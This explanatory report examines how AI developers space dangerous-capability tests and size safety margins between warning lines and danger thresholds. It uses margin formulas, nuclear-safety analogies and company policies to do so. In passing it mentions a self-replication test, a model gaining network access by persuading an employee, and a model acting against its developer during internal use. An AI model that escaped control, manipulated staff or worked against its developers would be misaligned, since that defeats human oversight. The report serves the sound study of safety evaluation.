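# How Often to Test Frontier AI Models, and How Wide a Safety Margin to Leave

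## Warning tests, danger thresholds and the gap between them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for skills that could lead to large-scale harm. The tests usually cover help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. A dangerous-capability test is a set of tasks in one of these areas and a method for scoring the model's attempts. Some tests take much more effort than others. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers tests ranging from automatic question sets that take days to trials in which novices attempt a harmless version of an attack, some with the model's help and some without.

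Developers run these tests to find out whether a model has reached a danger threshold, the level of capability at which it would need stronger safeguards than it has. Safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and controls on what users can get the model to do. For example, if a developer judges that its present safeguards would not be enough for a model that can break into a well-defended company network with no human help, that ability is a danger threshold.

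Companies set out such thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies on what they will test for and how they will respond. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI, that version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on frameworks of this kind. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic changed its commitments, separating its own plans for each threshold from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not unconditionally promise to follow alone.

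Companies use different terms. Anthropic has used "capability thresholds" and "red lines". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", each defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones.

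### Why developers act before the threshold

A developer who waits to act until a model breaks into a defended network has waited too long, because by then anyone who steals the model's weights gets that capability too. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at the Critical level during development, regardless of release plans. At the High level, the company only needs them in place before deploying the model.

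Safeguards also take time to build. In 2024, Anthropic was preparing the security standard for its next capability level. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* said the standard would change every aspect of employees' daily work. About 8% of the company's staff already worked in areas related to security. The response time runs from the start of a test round until safeguards are working, and capability may keep growing throughout.

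Developers set a warning line, a test result that requires them to act before a model reaches the danger threshold. The distance between the two is called the safety margin, or safety buffer. Google DeepMind built its first framework (2024) around "early warning evaluations", which it promised to run often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly committed the company to checking that its models were "sufficiently far below" its thresholds, but did not give a number for the distance.

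Anthropic staff often called the warning line a yellow line. Evan Hubinger, who worked on stress-testing the company's safety methods, described it as the score past which Anthropic could no longer rule out the red-line capability. The red line is higher, at the point where the capability would definitely be present. On this account, the developer does not know whether a model between the two lines is dangerous. A staff member explained in the discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* that after a yellow-line result, the company had to pause training and deployment until it either had better safeguards or had designed and run new tests that showed the model to be below the red line.

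OpenAI reached this position over cyberattacks in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. It based this on a few days of internal test results and on expert judgement. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

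Hubinger's definition concerns the model being tested now. A margin also has to cover the model the developer will have by the next round of tests, and Anthropic at first kept a separate buffer for that. Its staff described the yellow-line tests as one buffer, enough to rule out the red line. They described the red line as a second buffer, set a factor of six in effective compute below models that would actually be dangerous. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a sixfold increase means a performance gain equal to training the baseline model with six times the compute. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, which are easier to add up.

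### Two ways to set the line lower

One way is to test for something easier. For the network attack, the easier task might be to exploit a published flaw in a single undefended practice machine. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, define such precursors as "but for" skills, simpler abilities without which the harmful act is impossible. Their example is a thief who wants the contents of a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. Before that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Pistillo and Stix borrow the approach from nuclear safety, where engineers draw trees of the events that lead to an accident. They would place each precursor on a gradient that ends at the red line.

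Removing a step from a hard test can produce an easier one. Anthropic's test of whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running included registering a misspelled version of a web domain. One of the company's staff explained that it could drop that step from the yellow-line version because there are a limited number of good misspellings of Anthropic's own domain. The shorter test took less work to run, and a model that failed it would also have failed the full test.

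The whole method depends on that last property. A model's failure at the precursor task (P) is reassuring only if every model that can do the dangerous task (D) can also do P. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that a test of this kind offers little assurance if there is another path to the dangerous task that the testers did not foresee. For example, a model might get into the company network by persuading an employee to reveal a password. It would then need no skill at exploiting software, and its low score on the practice machine would have falsely reassured the developer.

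The other way is to keep the dangerous task and lower the pass mark. If a developer builds 100 imitation company networks and sets the danger threshold at 50 successful break-ins, it could set the warning line at 20. The developer no longer has to assume that one skill depends on another, because the warning and the danger are on the same scale. But on a hard test, scores can stay at zero for several generations of models. During that time the developer cannot tell how close a model is to succeeding, and the first score above zero may leave little time before a model reaches the danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes a compromise that some developers are trying, which is to give partial credit for steps along the way and so turn one hard task into a series of easier ones.

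In practice, developers mix the two. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus for autonomy in 2024, it used five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, all simpler than surviving and spreading in the real world. It set the yellow line at passing half of them, and counted a task as passed if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts.

### When the warning comes in time, and when it does not

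When a test raises no warning, the developer assumes that effective compute can safely grow by some further amount, even though nobody has trained the models this covers. The developer is less confident the larger the increase, and schedules the next test before effective compute has grown by the assumed safe amount. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe three ways this can turn out.

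In the scenario developers intend, the precursor appears well before the danger. Suppose models learn to exploit the practice machine three doublings of effective compute before they can break into the defended network. A developer that tests at every doubling will find the precursor at most one doubling after it appears, leaving at least two doublings to build safeguards.

The same gap doesn't help a developer that tests too rarely. If four doublings pass between tests, a model could lack both skills in one round and have both in the next. Barnett and Thiergart describe a version of this failure in which the gap turns out to be smaller than the developer expected, so a testing schedule that looked safe was too slow.

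In their last scenario, no precursor skill appears before the dangerous one, so there is no warning period. The two skills might appear together because a third factor produces both. For instance, a better way of prompting or equipping models could raise performance on the practice machine and the defended network at the same time.

If tests come too far apart, a developer can fix this by testing more often or by choosing a precursor that appears earlier. Scores on easy tests can rise quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise (a set of security puzzles) in August 2025, and a different model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If the warning line had been 50%, the August round would have raised no warning and the November round would have overshot the line by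 26 points. Puzzles like these cover only part of a real attack, so a score of 76% doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

If a model gains the precursor skill and the dangerous one at the same time, more frequent testing shortens the time for which the danger goes unnoticed, but it gives nobody time to prepare. How much this matters depends on the danger. For misuse by outsiders, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a thorough test of the finished model could still catch the problem, and the developer could then hold back the release, provided that nobody steals the weights first. But a model that acts against its developer may do harm while it is being trained and used inside the company.

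The intended scenario therefore assumes that precursors exist, that testers can measure them, and that they appear early enough before the danger to leave time to act. Barnett and Thiergart think none of these assumptions has good support today. They argue mainly that no method exists for predicting how large the gap will be, or even that there will be one, and rely much less on examples of a precursor that failed to appear. They also grant that some orderings are predictable, since a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. It seems reasonable to expect models to master some steps of a long attack before the whole, but how long before has to be measured and may well differ from one danger to the next.

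### What uses up the margin

Even where a precursor comes first, part of the margin has to cover errors. The first source of error is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. A success proves that the model has a skill, but a failure may only mean that the testers used poor methods, so Barnett and Thiergart treat test results as lower bounds on capability. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, advises testers to give a model at least some extra training in following instructions and using tools, and the best supporting software available. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the testers got the model to do and what a skilled user could. It can widen after a test because outsiders keep finding better techniques, often soon after a release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for this.

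Forecast error is the difference between the capability that a developer predicted for a future model and the capability it later measures. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped one day to predict precisely how much more capable its next model would be in a given area, which suggests that it could not do so then. Measurement noise is random variation in a score that reflects no change in the model. If the warning line is 20 break-ins out of 100, the same model might score 18 in one run and 22 in another, and only the second run would trigger the warning.

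A developer that fears its safety margin is too thin can run its early warning tests more often or change the thresholds that trigger a warning. Google DeepMind, which calls these "alert thresholds", lists both options in its framework for cases where progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. More frequent testing takes more staff and time, and lower thresholds produce more false alarms, which are warnings for models that are not dangerous. Testing too rarely or setting thresholds too high risks a miss, where a dangerous model triggers no warning in time.

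## How the test interval and the safety margin depend on each other

A developer that tests every six months needs a wider safety margin than one that tests every month, because its models can gain more capability between rounds. How much wider depends on how fast capability grows, how long safeguards take to build and how wrong a test result can be. The formula below, derived for this report, combines these factors. It is not an industry standard or a legal rule, though nuclear engineers add up errors in much the same way.

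All the quantities are in doublings of effective compute, so a fourfold gain followed by an eightfold gain counts as two doublings plus three.

### Building up the margin

The developer in the earlier example has a danger threshold of a model that can break into a defended company network. In January, its newest model scores just under the warning line. This is the worst position a developer can be in after a round without a warning, because the model is as close to the line as it can get and nobody has started on safeguards.

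Training continues until the next round in July, when the model scores above the line. The developer needs three months from the start of that round to finish testing and get safeguards working. By October, capability has grown for nine months since the reassuring result in January. The margin therefore has to cover growth over the test interval plus the response time.

The January score also understated what the model could do, because the testers lacked tools that a skilled attacker would have. If those tools are equivalent to a fivefold increase in effective compute, the model was already 2.3 doublings more capable than its score suggested, and this elicitation gap adds to the growth.

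Chance plays a part too. Capability may grow faster than the developer forecast, and the January score may have been unluckily low. The developer can't know either error in advance, but it can estimate their usual size from past forecasts and repeated tests, and leave room for a bad case. The whole margin is then:

margin = growth rate × (test interval + response time) + elicitation gap + z × combined random error

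combined random error = √(forecast error² + measurement noise²)

Forecast error and measurement noise are expressed as standard deviations, and z is the number of standard deviations the developer leaves room for. If the errors follow a bell curve, a z of 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that they will exceed the part of the margin set aside for them, and a z of 2.33 reduces that chance to 1%. The 5% applies to a model that was just under the warning line in January. A model that was well below the line would have to improve more to become dangerous, so it is less likely to do so before the safeguards are ready.

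Choosing z means judging what chance of a miss is acceptable, which mathematics can't settle. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls for the same kind of judgement when it recommends that companies state how much risk of harm they would accept and use this to help set their capability thresholds.

### Why some errors add up and others partly cancel

Weak elicitation always lowers a model's score, so a developer that runs a test ten times with the same poor tools will underestimate the model every time. Because averaging the results won't remove this error, the safety margin has to cover the whole gap between the model's measured and actual capability.

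Random errors can partly cancel. For example, growth may beat the forecast when the January score happened to be too high. Both errors are unlikely to be large and in the dangerous direction at once. Statisticians combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If forecast error is 0.4 doublings and measurement noise is 0.3, the combined error is 0.5, whereas simple addition would give 0.7.

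This only works if the errors are independent. If a developer uses the same noisy score to forecast growth and to check the warning line, it may get both wrong together. If the errors always move together, the right figure is 0.7 after all.

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they choose a trip set point, the instrument reading at which a reactor's protection system acts. The safety limit bounds the range in which analysis has shown the plant to be safe. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes two gaps between the set point and this limit. One allows for the instruments' response time and how conditions may swing during an accident. The other allows for measurement biases and uncertainties, and any change in them over time.

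The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses an engineering standard that treats these errors much as the formula above does. According to the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), engineers combine random, independent errors statistically and then add the non-random ones. They may simply add errors that depend on each other.

The NRC guide also describes a long-running discussion about drift, the slow change in an instrument between calibrations. In its example, the manufacturer says an instrument drifts by 0.25% of its range in six months, but the plant will calibrate it only every 24 months. Multiplying by four gives 1%. Treating the drift in each of the four half-years as an independent error and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%. According to the standard, the larger estimate is the cautious one for setting a margin.

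The formula multiplies capability growth by time because growth resembles drift in one direction. Forecast errors may partly cancel, for example if a new training method speeds up progress unexpectedly in one half-year and a delayed data centre slows it in the next. But if the developer has misjudged the underlying trend, the error grows in proportion to the interval, so longer intervals need a wider safety margin than the growth term alone suggests.

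A developer also has to estimate the random errors from few examples. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), an earlier draft that was not official policy, explains that engineers want at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of all errors will fall within their estimate. With a small sample, they must therefore assume a larger spread than they observed. For a one-sided limit and a sample of ten, standard statistical tables give 2.91 in place of the 1.645. A developer with ten past forecasts would thus need nearly twice the allowance for random error that the simple formula suggests. Under the standard that the NRC endorses, engineers with too little data even for this should set an outer bound on the error and document their reasons for it.

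At each calibration, nuclear engineers compare the set point they find with the one they left last time. Under the NRC draft, an unexpectedly large change may mean that the equipment or the error calculation is faulty, even if the change was in the safe direction. An AI developer could usefully compare the growth in each round of tests with the forecast in the same way, and recalculate the margin if growth was well outside the expected range.

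The comparison with reactors is limited because an engineer can usually check an instrument against a known pressure or temperature, while an AI developer has no model of known danger to calibrate its tests against. The developer also has to convert a score on a break-in test into doublings of effective compute before it can use the formula.

### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 3.17 doublings. The developer tests every six months and needs three months to respond. The elicitation gap is fivefold, the combined random error is 0.5 doublings, and z is 1.645.

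Effective compute grows by 2.4 doublings in nine months (3.17 per year × 0.75 years). The elicitation gap adds 2.3, and random error adds 0.8 (1.645 × 0.5). The total is about 5.5 doublings, a 46-fold margin. The developer would have to set its warning line at a level that models reach with about one forty-sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous.

If effective compute instead grows 81-fold a year, the growth rate in doublings is twice as high, so the growth term rises to 4.8 doublings. The gap and the random error stay the same, and the margin becomes about 7.9 doublings, or 240-fold.

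Testing more often shrinks only the part of the margin that covers growth between tests:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 3 months | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 5.5 doublings (46-fold) | 4.7 doublings (27-fold) | 3.9 doublings (15-fold) |
| 81-fold | 7.9 doublings (240-fold) | 6.3 doublings (80-fold) | 4.7 doublings (27-fold) |

At ninefold growth, halving the test interval reduces the required margin by 0.8 doublings. Halving the elicitation gap, from fivefold to 2.5-fold, reduces it slightly more, by one doubling. Even a developer that tested continuously would still need a margin of 3.9 doublings, because capability grows while it builds safeguards and its tests would be no more accurate. At 81-fold growth, halving the interval reduces the margin by 1.6 doublings, so it helps more than halving the elicitation gap.

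A developer that already has a warning test can also use the formula to work out how often to run it. With a 32-fold margin (five doublings) and the other figures unchanged, tests could be four months apart at ninefold growth, but only about two weeks apart at 81-fold growth. If a round of tests takes longer than that, as trials with human participants may well do, the developer needs a wider margin, a faster response or slower growth.

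Some margins are too narrow however often the developer tests. The earlier example, in which models could exploit a practice machine three doublings before they became dangerous, assumed perfect tests. With imperfect tests, the elicitation gap and random error alone use up 3.1 doublings, so a test on the practice machine could come too late. Anthropic's factor of six, or 2.6 doublings, would also be too narrow if it had to cover everything, but Anthropic had a separate buffer for the uncertainty in a single round. If the factor of six had to cover only growth, it would last nearly ten months at ninefold growth a year and about five months at 81-fold.

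The elicitation gap is probably the least certain number in the example. If fivefold is only the average, and the true gap varies between models with a standard deviation of one doubling, that variation counts as a random error. It raises the combined error from 0.5 to 1.1 doublings and the margin from 46-fold to 93-fold. In this example, uncertainty about the gap therefore adds one doubling to the margin, while testing every six months instead of every three adds 0.8. At moderate growth rates, this uncertainty can add more to the margin than doubling the test interval would, but only if the interval is short.

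Another assumption is that growth is steady. A new training method might add several doublings at once, and an error allowance based on years of steadier growth would not cover that.

### Pausing training at the warning

A developer can remove part of the growth term by stopping training when a model crosses the warning line. The growth rate then multiplies only the test interval, plus any time training continued during the tests. If the developer pauses as soon as the July round begins, the margin in the ninefold example falls from 5.5 to 4.7 doublings. Halving the interval has the same effect here, because either change removes three months of growth.

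The pause has to cover every training run that could produce a more capable model, and it has to last until the safeguards work. If a developer sets its margin assuming it will pause, but then keeps training because a competitor is about to release a model, its margin will be too narrow.

Pausing training helps much less with a model that is already public, because its elicitation gap can keep widening during the pause. For a released model, the formula should therefore use the gap that the developer expects by the time new safeguards are in place. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access or withdraw it, unless the weights have been published or stolen.

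### What European rules require of a margin

A rule in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers much of what the formula covers. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show this by other means. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties underlying the Code since 2 August 2026.

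Under Measure 4.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, companies that sign the Code define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must then include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Measure 4.1 lists what the margin must allow for. One item is change in the sources of risk, such as capability gains after the assessment, which corresponds to the growth term. Another is the weakness of the assessments themselves. The examples are under-elicitation, which is the elicitation gap, and the past accuracy of similar assessments, which a developer would use to estimate its random error.

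The formula leaves out the last item, safeguards that fail. In the formula, the danger ends once safeguards are in place, but the Code expects companies to consider that someone may get around them, switch them off or subvert them. One way to include this is to extend the response time until the safeguards have withstood serious attempts to defeat them. In the example, if the developer finished its safeguards in October but needed another three months to fix holes in them, the margin would widen by 0.8 doublings at ninefold growth.

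Measure 4.1 doesn't mention response time, but Measure 4.2 partly addresses it. Under Measure 4.2, a company must act when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. What counts as "soon" should depend on how long the company needs to build safeguards, but the Code lets the company decide.

It also gives no number for the margin and no method for calculating one. It requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". With the same test results, one company could choose a twofold margin and another a fiftyfold margin, and both could argue that they had complied.

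Companies would at least have to explain their choice to the EU's AI Office. The report a company submits on each model must describe the safety margins in detail, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Each company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached, and may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could use the estimate to work out the growth rate the company expects and how unsure the company is. Outsiders may see less, because companies can remove sensitive details from the summaries they publish.

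A developer can draft a policy to fit the Code without specifying how wide its safety margins should be. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out a possible policy for an imaginary developer, though METR does not recommend it as a way to make risk acceptable. The developer would run light tests at each doubling of effective compute and a full assessment at least every six months, with a few exceptions. The November version calls for "appropriate safety margins" but does not specify their width.

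*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of company policies, finds the same weakness in Google DeepMind's framework. It gave the company 10% for the frequency of its evaluations, partly because the framework mentions a safety buffer without describing it or saying what determines how often tests take place. It also criticized a schedule that depends on noticing a jump in capability, since by then the jump may be too large for safeguards to catch up. Because the framework specifies neither the margin nor the interval in the formula, nobody outside the company can check one against the other.

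### When a round of tests can miss the danger altogether

The formula assumes that a model well above the warning line will set off a warning at the next round of tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) drop this assumption in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They ask how likely a set of tests is to detect that a model has crossed a threshold, and how late the detection is likely to come.

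The mathematical model places all dangers on a single scale and assumes that each test can detect danger at a certain level. Its main input is a sensitivity function, which gives the rate at which the tests detect danger at each level. The rate is high where evaluators have many good tests and close to zero where they have hardly any. The other inputs are the AI system's true level of danger and the threshold that policymakers care about. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected.

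The chance of missing a crossing depends on how far the system has gone past the threshold and how sensitive the tests are over that range. If the detection rate is constant, the chance is e^(−rate × distance). At a rate of 0.5 per unit, a system five units past the threshold has an 8% chance of going unnoticed. If the rate varies, the integral of the rate from the threshold to the system's true level replaces rate × distance.

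Bova and colleagues measure failure by bias and lag. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true level of danger. Since their tests never detect a danger that isn't there, any error makes the estimate too low. Lag is the average time between a crossing and its detection, counting only the crossings that the tests eventually detect. They separately calculate the chance that the tests never detect a crossing.

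The illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak set that has a quarter of its detection rate. When each set's sensitivity is the same at every danger level, the average lag is 0.5 time steps for the strong tests and 1.5 for the weak ones. The weak tests still do fairly well overall, missing the crossing in just under 10% of cases, because there are more chances to detect it as danger rises.

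When the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests, the strong set misses about 10% of crossings and the weak set 40%. Yet the weak set's average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 time steps, because it now misses many of the crossings it would previously have detected late, and missed crossings do not count towards the average. A developer that reported only how quickly it had noticed past dangers could therefore appear to improve as its tests got worse.

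In another case, the threshold lies beyond the point where testing drops off, and both sets miss more than 80% of crossings. If evaluators instead put nearly all their effort into levels above 6, their estimates are far too low when danger reaches the threshold at 5, and they detect it about one time step later than with even coverage. Strong tests at the top of the scale can still find the danger eventually, but too late for anyone to prepare.

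The paper also simulates how a set of tests might develop under competition. In the simulation, companies fund testing generously at first, then invest less in new tests as the commercial rewards grow. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, so the dangers seem well understood. Then systems become too capable for the tests to measure accurately, the bias grows suddenly just past the threshold, and the chance of detecting the crossing becomes very low. This result comes from the assumed fall in investment, so it illustrates a risk and doesn't forecast what companies will do.

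Bova and colleagues advise splitting a limited testing budget between tests close to current capabilities and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who only test near current capabilities can underestimate danger by a growing amount, because they use past estimates to decide which tests to build next. Those who only test for the threshold won't see the trend towards it, and may wrongly conclude that it is far away. Starting late makes these problems worse, because it leaves less time to build the tests and less data on how fast danger is rising.

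The same equations can give a safety margin, although the paper does not use them for this. Suppose a developer sets its warning line some distance below the danger threshold. The chance that a model crosses the whole distance without setting off a warning is e^(−detection rate × distance). To keep that chance at 5%, the distance must be about three divided by the detection rate, which is 1.5 units at a rate of 2 and 6 units at a rate of 0.5. Tests that are a quarter as sensitive need four times the margin, not counting any allowance for response time.

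The test interval does not appear in that calculation. Bova and colleagues assume that repeating an old test gives the same result, so only tests at levels the system has newly reached provide new information. Running the same tests twice as often would lead to some earlier detections but would not make a complete miss less likely. The assumption is too pessimistic about measurement noise, which a second run can reduce, but it is realistic for poor elicitation, because a test that misses a capability for lack of the right tools will miss it again next month.

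A real developer can't yet use the equations to work out how wide its margin should be. They assume there are no false alarms, and they cover only evidence that a system can do something dangerous, not evidence that it can't. A single scale also leaves out combinations, such as a system that can both plan a long attack and hide what it is doing. Bova and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to infer a detection rate from the published METR and Apollo Research evaluations they looked at. Testers could estimate the rate better by giving their tests to models they know have a dangerous skill, for example because they trained it in, and counting how often the tests detect it.

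## Spacing tests by effective compute

A developer can schedule its tests by how much its models have improved instead of by date. In 2023 and 2024, four companies published rules that called for new tests whenever effective compute, or something close to it, had grown by a factor of two, four or six. Such a rule fits easily into the margin formula because a fourfold test interval always uses up two doublings of the safety margin, whether that growth takes two years or two months.

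### How developers estimate effective compute

Raw training compute is easy to count, since it is the number of calculations that a developer's chips carry out during training. Effective compute also has to include better methods, and for that the developer needs a baseline. It trains a family of models of increasing size with the same methods, and measures how well each one predicts the next piece of text in a test set. The usual score is cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions. As training compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve towards a floor, because no model can predict everything that people write. Researchers often describe the curve with this equation:

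loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The developer estimates a, b and the floor from the baseline models. It then measures a new model's loss and solves the equation for the compute that the baseline methods would have needed to reach that loss.

Suppose the largest baseline model has a loss of 2.0, the floor is 1.5, and each doubling of compute removes 10% of the remaining distance to the floor. One doubling would lower the loss to 1.95, and a second to 1.905. If a new model has a loss of 1.905, its effective compute is four times that of the baseline model. If its raw training compute is only twice the baseline's, the other doubling came from better methods.

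The answer depends heavily on the fitted curve. If each doubling really removes 8% of the distance, the same score corresponds to a 5.8-fold increase, and a developer with a fourfold rule should have tested earlier. The problem grows as new models outperform the baseline family, because the developer has to extend the curve into a range where it has no baseline models to check it against.

In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) described effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning adjusts the model afterwards. The company named cross-entropy loss as one way to track effective compute.

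Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a narrower definition, which counted only a pretrained model's gains on relevant tasks. Anthropic planned to calculate a weighted score from several datasets related to its danger thresholds, such as coding and science. It tied its tests to this measure, but called the method "an open research question" and said that it might switch to a similar metric.

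### The twofold, fourfold and sixfold rules

Anthropic published the first of these numbers in September 2023. It said it would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

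Anthropic gave practical reasons for not testing continuously. Developers train models in a few separate sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious test probably requires fine-tuning the model first. It said the buffer was larger than the interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. It did not explain why it chose a fourfold interval over a threefold or fivefold one. For more dangerous levels of capability, it suggested that testing at every doubling might be appropriate.

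Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised tests as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI gave no reason for choosing a twofold threshold.

In its first framework, Google DeepMind chose to space tests by sixfold increases in effective compute, each of which it estimated would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That estimate fits the common practice of enlarging a model and its training data together. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so a sixfold increase allows each to grow by a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.4.

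NAVER (2024), a South Korean internet company, also used a factor of six, but applied it to "performance". Taken literally, this would not work for most test scores, because a model that already solves 20% of a test's tasks can improve at most fivefold and so could never trigger the rule. NAVER added that the amount of compute could serve as an indicator, because AI systems usually perform better as they get bigger. The rule makes more sense if the factor of six applies to compute.

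### What a sixfold buffer leaves for errors

Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, the worst case is again a model that scores just below the warning line. It has a sixth of the effective compute it would need to be dangerous, and the developer may increase this fourfold before testing again, so by the next round the model could have two thirds of the dangerous amount. That leaves only a factor of 1.5, or 0.6 doublings, for everything else that can go wrong.

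Testing itself uses up some of that margin. In 2025, Anthropic said that it should ideally finish a round of testing and decide how to respond to the results within about a month. If training continues during that month and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the remaining margin falls from a factor of 1.5 to 1.25. At 81-fold growth it falls to 1.04, which leaves almost no room for a weak test or an unlucky score.

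With a fivefold elicitation gap, the model that seemed to have two thirds of the dangerous amount would really have more than three times the dangerous amount. Yet Anthropic also relied on the buffer when its tests had understated what a released model could do. It would stop offering such a model to new customers, but it expected that the buffer would usually let existing customers keep using it. Anthropic's separate buffer for uncertainty within a single round of testing reduced the risk from such underestimates.

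The 2023 policy also capped the buffer. If a model triggered a warning, and analysis showed that the warning had come more than sixfold too early, Anthropic could design new tests and resume training once it confirmed that the model was not close to being dangerous. This kept early warnings from stopping training for long, but it meant the company would tend to remove any extra margin it discovered.

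On paper, Google DeepMind's testing interval and safety buffer were the same size, a sixfold increase in effective compute. It wanted warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within that increase of a critical level. If the next round came after exactly a sixfold increase, a model just short of the warning line in one round could reach the critical level on the day the next began. To be confident that every model will pass in time, testers have to make the test easier than their best estimate suggests. This adds a margin for errors in the test, but not for growth while the tests run.

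By 2025, Anthropic had a partial remedy. If a model was just barely below a danger threshold, Anthropic could allow less than the default fourfold increase in further training until stronger safeguards were in place. If a model seemed to be twofold below the threshold, for example, a fourfold increase would overshoot it by a factor of two. The lower limit was optional, and the company did not define "just barely" or say how much less training it would allow.

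### From compute to months

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by g^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to K and solving for t gives the time that a K-fold increase takes:

months = 12 × ln K / ln g

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a developer triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in one year, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. Progress at twice that rate would produce two years' growth in one, an 81-fold increase. The earlier worked example uses these growth rates. Anthropic offered them to explain what it meant by doubling the rate of progress, not as measurements of its own models.

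| Rule | Interval | Months at 9-fold yearly growth | Months at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 9.8 | 4.9 |

At the slower rate, a developer following the sixfold rule would go almost ten months between rounds if it had no other reason to test, while one following the twofold rule would test about every four months. At the faster rate, the twofold rule becomes hard to keep to, because if each round takes a month, the developer spends more than half its time testing.

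Spacing tests by raw compute alone would make the intervals much longer. In Anthropic's example, raw compute triples each year, so a fourfold increase takes 15 months. In that time, effective compute grows 16-fold, far more than a sixfold buffer can cover.

In the 2026 policy, Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as one sign that AI has begun to automate AI research, which is one of its danger thresholds. The doubling is measured against the fastest progress Anthropic has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models, and automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the change. If a developer's fourfold increases in effective compute start arriving every four months instead of every eight, it therefore has reason both to test more often and to suspect that its models have become dangerous in a new way.

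### Why developers chose this unit

A developer that spaces tests by effective compute doesn't need to predict how fast its models will improve, because it measures growth as it happens and tests sooner if progress speeds up. Choosing a calendar interval requires guessing the growth rate. If effective compute could grow anywhere from fivefold to 20-fold a year, a fourfold increase could take anywhere from 5.6 to 10.3 months.

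Spacing tests by effective compute makes the required safety margin more stable. In the worked example, with tests every six months, the required margin rose from 46-fold to 240-fold when yearly growth went from ninefold to 81-fold. With a test at every fourfold increase and the other figures unchanged, it would rise only from 61-fold to 106-fold. It would still rise because capability grows during the three months the developer needs to respond, but the part that covers the test interval would stay fourfold.

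Developers can also apply the rule during training. Large training runs can take months, and a single run may increase a model's effective compute well over fourfold. Developers monitor loss throughout a run anyway, so they can notice when the model passes the fourfold threshold and pause to test it. In 2025, Anthropic also used effective compute to decide when to stop training. If it had a model that needed stronger security than it could provide, it would not train another model of equal or greater capability, defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute", until the security was ready.

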